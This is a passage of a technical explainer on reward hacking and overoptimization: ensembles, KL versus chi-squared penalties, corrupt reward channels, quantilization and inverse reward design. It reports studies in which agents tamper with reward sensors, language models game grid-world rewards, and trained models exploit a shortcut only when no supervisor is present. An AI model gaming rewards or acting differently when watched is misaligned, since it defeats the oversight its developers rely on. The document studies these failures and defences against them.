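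Reinforcement learning was harder to control. It usually maximizes the expected score minus a *KL penalty*, which is a weight times the policy's KL divergence from the initial policy. Without this penalty, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not prevent it. They prevented it when combined with a small penalty of weight 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final quality. In these experiments, caution about the reward reduced quality less than restricting the whole policy did.

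The results were less encouraging when Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues used real human preferences in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then turned each one into five reward models. All 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two reward models with different pretraining scored the same 16 answers, their top-scored answers differed more than half the time.

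This diversity made ensembles more useful. On a Reddit summarization task, best-of-*n* summaries beat the original policy's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five models that shared their pretraining, and 90% with five that did not. Most of the benefit here came from having different models, and the rule for combining their scores mattered little. Averaging was usually at or near the top, and using the most pessimistic model's score was generally worse than the alternatives.

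Reinforcement learning still found errors that all the models shared:

- A chat assistant began to answer in lists. Lists made up about 8% of the answers in the human preference data and about half of the answers after training.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became short and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains little that can be wrong.

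All five models approved in each case, so measuring their disagreement gave no warning. Ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers in their training data. Far from that data, their members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a result consistent with this pattern. As an ensemble of unbiased reward models grows, optimizing it approaches the result of optimizing the true reward. If the models share a bias, the result instead approaches the best policy for the biased reward.

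Ensembles also need extra memory and computation, even in their more efficient versions, as Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. The kind that was most useful in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests needs the most computation, because each member must be pretrained separately.

### Why a KL penalty may not help

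Developers use a KL penalty to keep the policy close to the original, hoping it will stay where the reward model is reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this fails if the reward model's errors have heavy tails. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Suppose the original policy's answers score above *t* with probability $1/t^2$, and the highest scores are all errors. A new policy copies the original but produces scores above *t* with probability $10/t$, which raises the average score by about 20. If *t* is 1,000, the new policy gives such answers 1% of the time, and its KL divergence from the original is 0.08. If *t* is a million, it gives them once in 100,000 answers, and the KL divergence is only 0.00015. Increasing *t* can therefore make the KL penalty as small as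 desired without reducing the average reward.

The two policies behave almost identically, so average quality doesn't change. All of the gain comes from very rare answers with absurdly high scores. This wouldn't work if scores were normally distributed, because extreme scores would be too rare in the original policy. With a standard deviation of 1, raising the average score by 20 would require a KL divergence of at least 200.

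Kwa and colleagues also proved that if error and quality are independent and both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, then quality rises without bound as the KL penalty weakens. As in the earlier rule for interpreting a single extreme reading, the tail of the errors determines the outcome.

They then checked two open reward models. The scores looked roughly normal in most tests, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text that would earn an extreme score from Starling 7B, the larger of the two. The best they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of about 0.33 for ordinary answers. That text was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13 while raising the average score by only about 0.02. These results make a catastrophe of this kind unlikely for these reward models, but the search covered a tiny part of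 the possible texts. Even with heavy tails, the proof shows only that such policies exist, and training might not find them.

Light tails don't guarantee safety either. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, possibly because their reward models had heavier tails than these two. Kwa and colleagues suspect instead that the independence assumption is wrong, because whatever makes a reward model overrate an answer may also make the answer worse. They give an example in which even an unbiased reward model with light-tailed errors fails. Suppose quality follows a standard normal distribution. The model scores answers of quality between −1 and 1 with an error whose standard deviation is 2, and scores all other answers exactly. Excellent answers are so rare that almost all of the very highest scores go to overrated ordinary ones.

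### Penalizing large changes in probability

A different penalty blocks the trick with rare answers. The *chi-squared divergence* is half the average squared change in an answer's relative probability:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \tfrac12\,E_{y\sim\pi_0}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}-1\right)^2\right].$$

The chi-squared penalty squares the ratio of new to old probabilities, so turning a one-in-a-trillion answer into a one-in-100,000 answer incurs a large penalty. In the heavy-tailed example, this penalty stays at about 50 for every large *t*, while the KL divergence shrinks toward zero. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argued in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that KL penalties are too weak to prevent overoptimization, and they built the chi-squared penalty into training. Their method changes one line of Direct Preference Optimization, a common way to train on preferences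 without a separate reward model.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, applied the same idea to choosing among finished answers. They first showed why best-of-*n* fails. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the original policy's answers. Best-of-*n* can make any answer up to *n* times as likely, including those with the worst errors, so the average error in the chosen answer's score can grow to $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. If quality runs from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, that limit is 0.1 with 4 candidates, 0.5 with 100 and 1 with 400, where it guarantees nothing. But with too few candidates, there may be no good answer to choose. Even at the best *n*, the worst-case loss shrinks only as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the best possible method achieves a loss proportional to $\varepsilon$.

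Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, aims for the policy that maximizes the expected score minus $\beta$ times the chi-squared divergence. That policy multiplies each answer's original probability by

$$\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\},$$

where $\hat r(y)$ is the reward model's score and $\lambda$ is a threshold. The algorithm approximates it in three steps:

1. Sample *n* answers and score them.
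2. Set $\lambda$ so that the multipliers average 1.
3. Go through the answers in order, accept each with a probability proportional to its multiplier, and return the first one accepted.

Under a chi-squared penalty, the multiplier grows in proportion to how far a score exceeds the threshold, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially with the score. Suppose ordinary answers all score 1, and one answer in 1,000 has the flaw from the earlier example and scores 8. With $\beta$ = 1, the best policy gives the flawed answer 52% of the time under a KL penalty and 0.8% of the time under a chi-squared penalty.

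Huang and colleagues proved that this method achieves the best possible worst-case loss, up to a constant factor, if $\beta$ is set correctly. For any fixed $\beta$, its guarantee does not get worse as *n* grows. They tested it on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, using the small language model Phi-3-Mini. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with taking a single answer:

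| Reward model | Best of 8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 |

Pessimism prevented a loss with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the two strongest. Many of the differences, here and on other tests, were within the margin of error. The table shows results for the best $\beta$ on each task, which a developer would struggle to find without knowing the correct answers.

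The chi-squared penalty treats all departures from the original policy alike, including those toward better answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider this too conservative and penalize individual answers instead. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. When this network predicts badly, the answer is probably unlike the typical ones, so they subtract a multiple of the prediction error from the answer's score. Exploration methods in reinforcement learning add the prediction error instead, to reward an agent for finding something new.

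Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on GSM8K, then tested it there and on two other sets of reasoning problems. They used 512 candidates from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, scored by OASST. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
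| BBH-Hard | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The last column shows the results of ignoring the reward model's score and picking the most typical answer. On the two tests that the predictor had not trained on, this worked better than using the score at all, partly because the reward model was weak. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how much caution would hurt results with a good reward model, where an unusual answer with a high score might well be the best available.

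### Capping and discounting scores

A developer can also cap the scores directly. In the earlier example, one answer in 1,000 wrongly scores 8. If the developer caps every score at 4 and breaks ties at random, then with 10,000 candidates, about 30% of the answers at the cap are flawed, and the chosen answer's average quality rises from 0 to 1.55. Without the flaw, the same cap would lower the average quality from 2.72 to 2.21, because the reward model could no longer separate very good answers from the best. A cap at 8 would have no effect, so the developer needs to know roughly how high answers without the flaw can score. The same is true when developers clip rewards while training models to write GPU code.

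Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophe they describe, but they warn against bounding a reward whose extreme values are accurate. A trading program with capped rewards, for example, would be penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one. The cap also has to apply to each score separately. If a developer instead applies a bounded function to the *average* score and keeps the KL penalty, heavy-tailed errors again allow a policy to get nearly all the available reward without improving its answers.

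*Discounting* reduces a reward according to how uncertain it is. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) measures uncertainty by how much several value networks disagree with each other and how much raters of the behavior disagree. Where either disagreement is high, the agent gives the reward less weight. In tests on small grid worlds and simulated walking and hopping robots, this cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% compared with nine other methods, and performance stayed competitive when the reward was correct. The raters were simulated, and the tests did not include language models.

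The method explicitly assumes that the gap between observed and true reward is large only where uncertainty is high. This assumption fails for Eisenstein and colleagues' chat assistant. Its five reward models all favored lists, so a discount based on their disagreement would have left the reward for lists almost unchanged.

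## Suspecting that the reward itself is corrupted

An agent could include false rewards in its model of the world and estimate how likely a given reward is to be genuine, instead of relying on disagreement between reward models.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, worked out what such an agent could learn. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward. The designers want a clean house, so the true reward for standing there is low.

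### A model of false rewards

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a *Markov decision process*, which specifies the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving between states and the rewards. The *corrupt reward Markov decision process* of Everitt and colleagues adds a corruption function $C_s$, which turns the true reward $R(s)$ in state *s* into the reward that the agent observes:

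$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(R(s)\big).$$

All rewards lie between 0 and 1. $C_s$ turns any true reward into 1 in the shower and leaves it unchanged in the kitchen, where the sensor works. The model also covers misspecified scores, such as the points the boat-racing agent gets for circling. It covers tampering too, in which case the false rewards appear in states that the agent reaches by interfering with its sensor.

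The corruption depends only on the state and the true reward, so the robot observes the same false reward of 1 every time it enters the shower.

Everitt and colleagues compare two agents. The first maximizes observed reward, as Q-learning does. It would go to the shower even if it had learned that the sensor was broken, because the observed reward there would still be 1. The second agent treats observed reward as evidence and maximizes expected true reward. If it infers that the shower's reward is probably false, it goes back to cleaning.

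In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) measured the gap between observed and true reward for language models in small grid worlds. In one grid, the agent should water tomatoes, but it can also use a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. GPT-5-mini earned an average observed reward of 13.26 and a true reward of 3.41. The maximum observed reward was about 55, so 13.26 wasn't high enough to look suspicious. The prompts didn't explain the goal or the rewards, so this result doesn't show that the model was seeking false reward.

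Training gave clearer evidence in another grid, where the observed reward penalizes a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, while the true reward always penalizes it. Before training, Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters scored poorly on both rewards. After training on the observed reward, the largest model earned about 40 in observed reward and 25 in true reward, a gap the untrained models didn't show. A model told to question whether the obvious move was best still developed the gap, but later.

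### What observed rewards cannot settle

The second agent seems clearly better, but it has to decide which rewards to doubt. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.6 for baking cakes. The true rewards may be 0 for the shower and 0.6 for baking, or they may be 1 for the shower and 0.4 for baking, with a faulty sensor overstating the baking reward. The robot observes the same rewards in both cases, but it loses 0.6 per step if it showers in the first case or bakes in the second.

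Everitt and colleagues proved that every agent has this problem if any true reward and any corruption are possible. Take any world and flip both functions:

$$R^-(s) = 1-R(s), \qquad C^-_s(x) = C_s(1-x).$$

The two flips cancel, since $C^-_s(R^-(s)) = C_s(R(s))$. The agent therefore observes the same rewards in both worlds and behaves the same way. If it earns a total true reward of *G* over *t* steps in the original world, it earns *t* − *G* in the flipped one.

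The proof then compares the agent's *regret* in the two worlds, which is how much less true reward it earns than the best policy would. Let *M* and *m* be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could earn in the original world. The highest possible total in the flipped world is *t* − *m*, so the two regrets add up to

$$(M-G) + \big[(t-m)-(t-G)\big] = M-m .$$

The agent's regret is therefore at least half of *M* − *m* in at least one of the worlds. The worst possible policy has a regret of *M* − *m*, so every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst agent. A robot that flips a coin between showering and baking loses 0.3 per step on average in both worlds, exactly this minimum.

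This result allows any corruption, so Everitt and colleagues next considered much easier worlds, where only a few states are corrupt and the agent can reach every state and stay there. Good states are also common: at least half of the states have a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least a tenth have 0.9 or more, and so on. Even then, an agent that uses rewards only as evidence can do almost as badly as possible.

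Suppose there are ten states, with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. The agent decides that 1.0 is too good to be true and settles in the state that shows 0.9. That is a good choice if every reward is genuine, but the state that shows 0.9 might really be worth 0.1, and the one that shows 0.1 might really be worth 1. Only two states would then be corrupt, and there would still be plenty of good ones. The agent observes the same rewards in either case, so it would stay where it is and lose 0.9 per step. With *n* states, the loss is 1 − 1/*n*.

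The same argument works whichever observed reward the agent prefers. Distrusting the highest reward only changes which state has to be corrupt for the agent to fail. The agent can fail this way without unusual beliefs, as long as its prior leads it to prefer one state over all the others.

These are worst cases. The second agent still earns the most true reward on average over the worlds in its prior, and it will do well if its prior is accurate. The theorem shows that observed rewards can't always correct a bad prior, however long the agent explores. To do better, the agent needs a reason to believe that corruption follows some pattern, or it needs another source of information.

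### Corruption that strikes at random

Corruption is easier to correct for when it affects only some visits to a state. Suppose a state's true reward is 0.5, but the agent observes 50 on ten of its 100 visits. The average observed reward is 5.45. If the agent drops the ten highest and ten lowest rewards, the rest average 0.5.

*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2025) builds this idea into Q-learning. Its algorithm estimates each reward with a trimmed mean, which limits the influence of extreme values. It also rejects any estimate outside a plausible range, which narrows as data accumulate. The algorithm tolerates arbitrarily large false rewards, as long as each reward has a fixed probability $\varepsilon < 1/2$ of being corrupt.

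Maity and Mitra proved that the algorithm learns about as fast as ordinary Q-learning does on clean data, but with a remaining error of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. No algorithm can avoid an error of that order, so making corruption a hundred times rarer reduces it only tenfold. They also note that heavy-tailed true rewards make the problem harder, because a genuine extreme reward then looks like a corrupt one. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) extends the setting to agents that sometimes also observe the wrong next state.

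Random errors can also be fairly harmless when developers train language models. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) analyzes training in which a program tests a group of answers, and a random fault sometimes reverses all of the group's rewards. If the fault has probability *p* and every answer in the group goes through the test, the average training update is 1 − 2*p* times the correct one. With a 20% chance of reversal, the average update is still in the right direction, at 60% of the correct strength. This calculation doesn't apply to verifiers that make systematic mistakes.

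The shower is the opposite case. All 100 visits return 1, so the trimmed mean is also 1.

### Corruption that stands out from its surroundings

The robot can't check the shower's reward against other rewards from the shower, but it can compare it with the rewards in nearby states. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019) showed in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* that an agent can identify false rewards this way if true rewards change gradually from state to state and false ones don't. Their result is a strong argument for suspicion, because the agent needs no other source of information.

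The designer first supplies a distance *d*(*x*, *y*) between any two states. True rewards must then satisfy

$$|R(x)-R(y)| \le d(x,y),$$

so nearby states have similar rewards. Two states conflict if their observed rewards differ by more than the distance between them. Mancuso and colleagues call corruption "spiky" if every corrupt state conflicts with genuine states more than any genuine state conflicts with all the others.

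One test grid has 25 cells, and two cells conflict if their displayed rewards differ by more than the number of moves between them. The agent starts in the bottom-right corner. True rewards fall from 10 at the goal in the top-left corner to 6 along the right and bottom edges. The other two corners display a false reward of 11 but are really worth 6. Each false corner conflicts with eight other cells, including a neighbor that displays 6, while no genuine cell conflicts with more than two. The goal conflicts with none, because the rewards rise gradually toward it.

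The detection algorithm has three steps:

1. Rank the states by how much they conflict with all the others.
2. Starting at the top, flag a state as corrupt if it conflicts with any state not yet flagged.
3. Stop at the first state that has no such conflicts.

In this grid, the algorithm flags the two false corners and then stops, because all remaining conflicts involve those corners. The agent replaces each flagged reward with the lowest value that the smoothness assumption allows. The goal is worth 10 and lies four moves from each false corner, so each corner must be worth at least 6, which happens to be its true reward.

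Mancuso and colleagues proved that the algorithm finds exactly the corrupt states when its assumptions hold. If some optimal policy also avoids all the corrupt states, an agent trained on the corrected rewards will learn an optimal policy. They tested a version that checks for corruption during training:

| Training | Observed reward | True reward | Episodes, first grid | Episodes, second grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
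| On the corrupt reward | 73 | 48 | 5,421 | 4,194 |
| On the true reward | 64 | 64 | 31,410 | 45,310 |
| On the corrupt reward, with detection | 64 | 64 | 57,000 | 94,380 |

With detection, the agent did as well as one that could see the true reward, but it needed 1.8 to 2.1 times as many episodes. Ordinary training on the corrupt reward was much faster because going straight to a false corner is easy to learn. The second grid also had corrupt cells in the path of the optimal policy, which violated a condition of the proof, but the agent still learned the best behavior.

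These grids fit the method unusually well because their designers chose rewards that rise one point at a time toward the goal. Many tasks have a large reward at the goal and little anywhere else. If the goal in the first grid were really worth 20, it would conflict with all 24 other cells. The algorithm would flag it before flagging the false corners and reduce its reward to 8. An agent using this method would therefore discard a discovery that was worth much more than its surroundings.

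The method can also miss corruption that spreads gradually. If the shower's steam affected the robot's sensor more as the robot approached, but each step added no more than the allowed change, no two states would conflict. An agent that tampered with its sensor to always show the same high reward would also produce smooth rewards from then on.

The choice of distance matters just as much. If the designer of the first grid allowed rewards to change by five points per move, both false corners would pass. Allowing only half a point would make genuine cells conflict with one another. Mancuso and colleagues say that learning the distance from data is a priority for future work. Until an agent can do that, the designer has to know how quickly true rewards vary, which is hard in a task where the agent is supposed to find unexpected solutions.

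Mancuso and colleagues also suggest a way to use the method even when it can't settle every case. Smoothness sets upper and lower bounds on each flagged state's true reward. If a supervisor can provide true rewards at a cost, the agent could request the one that would most reduce its possible loss.

### Feedback from other states

Asking a supervisor helps only if the answer reaches the agent uncorrupted. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so a robot whose sensor is faulty in the shower has no other source of information about the reward for showering. Everitt and colleagues proposed *decoupled feedback*, in which an agent in one state can learn about the reward of another. For example, while in the kitchen, the robot could ask someone whether it should stand in the shower.

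They illustrate the benefit with two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1. The agent knows that at most one state is corrupt, meaning that feedback the agent gets while in that state may be false:

| Type of feedback | Received in state 1 | Received in state 2 | Possible true rewards (state 1, state 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
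| Decoupled | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | (0, 1) |

Either reward could be false under ordinary feedback. With decoupled feedback, the agent could be wrong about either one only if both states were corrupt, which it knows is impossible. The high reward in this example is therefore genuine.

If at most *q* states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward by majority vote when more than 2*q* states provide feedback about it. With two corrupt states, five sources are enough, because at least three of them must be correct. A single source, such as a laboratory where the robot returns for evaluation, is enough if the designers have made sure that it isn't corrupt.

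Under these conditions, the agent that treats rewards as evidence eventually loses almost nothing per step, although it can suffer near-maximal regret with ordinary feedback. It reasons the same way in both cases, but here it has data from which it can detect a false reward.

Everitt and colleagues expect that occasional careful evaluations by a person would meet the condition, as would stories from which an agent could learn human values. Watching a person act may not be enough. In their example, the agent always sees the person trying to stay in a certain state. The agent would observe the same thing whether the person prefers that state or the agent misperceives what the person does there. An agent that considers errors unlikely will stay in that state, even if the person would rather be elsewhere.

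The majority vote works only if the error depends on where the agent receives the feedback. That assumption is reasonable for a broken sensor, but it fails if the supervisor is wrong about showers, because the robot will then get the same wrong answer in every room.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) applies a similar idea to actions. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and gets feedback on the other. Suppose work deserves a score of 1 and tampering a score of −1, but tampering adds 10 to any feedback the agent receives during that step. If the feedback were on the action the agent carried out, tampering would score 9 and work would score 1. With decoupled feedback, an agent that tampers 20% of the time gets an average bonus of 2 whichever action is being scored. Work then scores 3 on average and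 tampering 1, so training still favors work.

The corruption must add the same amount whatever the question. If tampering instead changed the feedback to 10 for questions about tampering and 0 for questions about work, then at the same 20% rate, tampering would score 1.2 on average and work 0.8, so training would favor tampering.

### Choosing at random among good options

When richer feedback isn't available, the agent can stop pursuing the highest reward. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed this idea as *quantilization*. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks them by expected value and picks one at random from a top fraction, such as the best 10%.

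This limits how much optimization can increase a risk. An agent that samples from the top 10% of actions chooses any given action at most ten times as often as one that samples from the whole original distribution. If ordinary actions cause a disaster once in a million decisions, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 100,000. An agent that maximizes expected value could choose the disastrous action every time.

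Everitt and colleagues applied the idea to corrupt rewards. Their agent visits every state, lists those whose observed reward is at least $\delta$, picks one at random and stays there. In the easy worlds described earlier, at least a fraction 1 − $\delta$ of all states qualify. If *q* of the *N* states are corrupt, the average true reward per step is therefore at least

$$\delta\left(1-\frac{q}{(1-\delta)N}\right).$$

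With a high $\delta$, the agent chooses among better states, but there are fewer of them, so it is more likely to pick a corrupt one. The bound is highest at $\delta = 1-\sqrt{q/N}$. With 1,000 states and one corrupt state, the best threshold is about 0.97, and at least 32 states meet it. The agent then loses at most about 0.06 per step, whereas the two earlier agents could lose almost 1.

Picking randomly among good states helps because agents seek high rewards, so an error that raises a reward also attracts the agent. Random choice would offer no advantage if corrupt states were unrelated to the states the agent preferred.

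The experiments used grids of 25 tiles. One tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. Another one, two or four were goal tiles, with a genuine reward of 0.9. The table shows the average true reward after a million steps:

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | Expected from an even choice among high-reward tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
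| 1 | 0.009 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 | 0.72 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilizer did much better with two or four goal tiles, but its results varied widely between runs because a run that settled on the corrupt tile earned almost no true reward. With one goal tile, it did worse than if it had chosen the goal tile and the corrupt tile equally often. Most tiles in these grids were worth only 0.1, so the theoretical guarantee didn't apply.

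Most real tasks don't let an agent collect high rewards by staying in one place, so it has to choose among policies. Picking randomly from the best-scoring policies can fail, since many of them may get their reward from the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues therefore designed a version of this method that favors policies whose rewards come from many different states. This version is impractical because it has to evaluate every possible policy.

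Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, studied quantilizers that imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations. These quantilizers have the best worst-case guarantee if the written reward can greatly overstate performance but can't understate it by much. In the reverse case, either pure imitation or pure optimization has the best guarantee. Quantilization is therefore suited to suspiciously high rewards, provided the demonstrations are good on whatever the written reward leaves out.

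Carey tested quantilizers on a car in a valley, a hopping robot and a pinball game, each with a reward that an agent could exploit. They earned more true reward than ordinary reinforcement learning in all three, but did somewhat worse on the car and pinball tasks than agents that imitated all the demonstrations. On the hopping task, only the quantilizer that imitated the top 1% of demonstrations did much better than plain imitation. Much of the protection may therefore have come from copying people.

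A related method, which *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls "hedging", limits how hard a language model optimizes a reward model. It aims to stop optimizing at the point where raising the score further starts to reduce true reward. In one simulation, the score was misleading only for the top 5% of 60,000 answers. With about 50 or more candidates, hedging gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-*n*. If the score always conflicts with true reward, the best setting is to use the original model's answers unchanged. Choosing the right setting requires some information about true reward.

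### Treating the written reward as evidence

All of these methods look for errors in the rewards the agent observes. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, instead ask what the designer meant by the reward function. Their example is a robot whose designer, Alice, expects it to encounter only dirt, grass and its target. Her reward function favors reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass, but it doesn't penalize lava because she never thought of it.

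Under inverse reward design, the robot assumes that Alice chose a reward function that produces good behavior in the environment she had in mind. If $\tilde w$ is the reward function she wrote and $w^*$ is the one she really wants, the model is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\beta\, E\big[\text{true reward under } w^* \text{ when the robot follows } \tilde w \text{ in training}\big]\Big).$$

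The parameter $\beta$ represents how good Alice is at designing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer from $\tilde w$ which reward functions Alice might really want. The training environment has no lava, so a function that heavily penalizes lava and one that ignores it would lead to the same behavior there. Alice's choice therefore provides no evidence about how she values lava, and the robot remains uncertain.

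The robot also has to plan cautiously. Suppose a route through lava is worth 10 points plus the unknown value of lava, and a detour is worth 8. If the lava's value is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10, the lava route averages 10 points, and a robot that maximizes expected reward will take it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot compares the worst cases, which are 0 for the lava route and 8 for the detour, so it takes the detour.

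The method can also handle a simple form of reward hacking. Suppose the robot has two sensors that always agreed in training, but in a new environment some cells register as the target on only one of them. The training data can't show which sensor Alice cared about, so the robot goes to a cell that registers as the target on both.

In simulated grids, the robot entered lava less often with this approach than when it followed the written reward literally. The approach still helped when the robot had only raw measurements and no explicit signal for lava. The task became much harder when the reward depended on a program that classified terrain as dirt, grass or target, because that program could easily misclassify lava as the target.

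Unfamiliarity makes this robot cautious, regardless of how high the reward is. The robot will therefore avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. The method also requires the true reward to be among the functions the robot considers, and it assumes that the designer's mistakes aren't systematic.

Inverse reward design also has trouble when the exploit already exists in the training environment, because it assumes that the written reward produces good behavior there. If the robot treats the actual boat race as the environment its designers had in mind, it will infer that they wanted it to circle the lagoon. It can avoid this mistake only if it knows that they pictured a race without that loophole.

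Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that agents would need to ask the designer follow-up questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) has the designer compare candidate reward functions, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines such questions with cautious planning. An agent that can ask the designer about the pot of gold doesn't have to choose between trusting the reward and avoiding the pot.

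## The case for pursuing high estimates

An agent can also test a high estimate by acting on it. If the estimate was too high, the agent wastes one attempt and corrects the estimate. An agent that avoids whatever looks too good never learns which of its high estimates were right. When an agent can gather its own data, the standard approach is therefore *optimism in the face of uncertainty*, in which the agent chooses the option with the highest upper bound on its value.

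### Why a mistake in this direction corrects itself

The best-known algorithms of this kind use an *upper confidence bound* (UCB), which Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Beyond Optimism*, describe as a value estimate plus a bonus that is larger for options with fewer tries. For rewards between 0 and 1, a standard version scores each option by

$$\text{average reward} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}},$$

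where *n* is the number of times the agent has tried that option and *t* is its total number of tries.

Suppose the boat can take one of two channels, and each passage earns either 1 point or nothing. The left channel has paid off 50 times in 100. The right channel pays off 60% of the time on average, but through bad luck it has paid off only once in five tries. An agent that follows the highest average will stay on the left, because the left's average is very unlikely ever to fall to the right's 0.2. A pessimistic agent will stay there too. An optimistic agent will go right, because the UCB scores are 0.5 + 0.31 = 0.81 for the left and 0.2 + 1.36 = 1.56 for the right. After about 15 more tries, the right channel's average should overtake the left's.

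If the right channel had really been worth 0.2, the agent would have gone back to the left after about 21 more tries, having lost about 6 points. If the agent stays on the left when the right is better, it loses 0.1 points per passage for as long as it plays.

The logarithm makes a neglected option's bonus grow slowly, so the agent eventually tries the option again, but less and less often. If the averages match the true values and one channel is worse by 0.1, the agent will take it in only about 2,500 of the first million passages.

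The same kind of argument that supported pessimism on fixed data shows why optimism suits an agent that can experiment. Suppose each estimate $V_i$ is within $b_i$ of the true value $\mu_i$. Let *c* be the option with the highest $V_i + b_i$, and let an asterisk mark the truly best option. Then

$$\mu_* \;\le\; V_* + b_* \;\le\; V_c + b_c \;\le\; \mu_c + 2b_c .$$

The optimistic agent therefore loses at most $2b_c$, twice the error bound of the option it chose. Trying that option shrinks the bound, so the agent can't keep making the same large mistake. A pessimistic agent loses at most $2b_*$, twice the error bound of the best option, but that bound never shrinks if the agent never tries that option.

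*Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how penalizing uncertainty can lead an agent to pass over the better action even when its estimates are right. If a familiar action is worth 1.0 with an uncertainty of 0.1, and an unfamiliar one is worth 1.2 with an uncertainty of 0.5, subtracting the uncertainty gives 0.9 and 0.7, which reverses their order. The agent then takes the familiar action, gets the 1.0 it is worth, and has no reason to reconsider.

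### What the trials have to be like

All of this assumes that the agent can afford its mistakes. Twenty-one poor passages cost the boat 6 points, but a hospital can't try a doubtful treatment on 21 patients to see whether its estimate was too high. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, calls optimism counterproductive on a fixed dataset, where there are no trials at all. (Xiao and colleagues' result that optimism can match pessimism in the worst case is a qualification to this.)

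Some methods are designed to limit the danger of the trials. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) guides exploration with an optimistic estimate of reward and a separate estimate of safety costs. Because the cost estimate is also optimistic, the method encourages safe behavior but doesn't guarantee it.

The agent also has to see the reward. Parisi and colleagues describe a corridor with a small coin at the left end and a large coin at the right. The agent starts near the left end and initially overrates every cell equally. If it can see its rewards, it tries each cell, lowers the estimates that were too high and learns to fetch the large coin. Suppose instead that it sees the coins' rewards only after pushing a button, which carries a penalty. It collects the small coin, sees no reward and keeps its high estimate. Since both coins still look equally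 good, it goes to the nearer one every time. It never pushes the button, because the penalty is known and its estimates are already at the maximum.

The proposed solution separates exploration from value estimates. The agent occasionally seeks out the state-action pair it has tried least, regardless of its estimated value. This guarantees that the agent eventually learns the best policy, provided that it sees each reward at least some of the time and certain other conditions hold.

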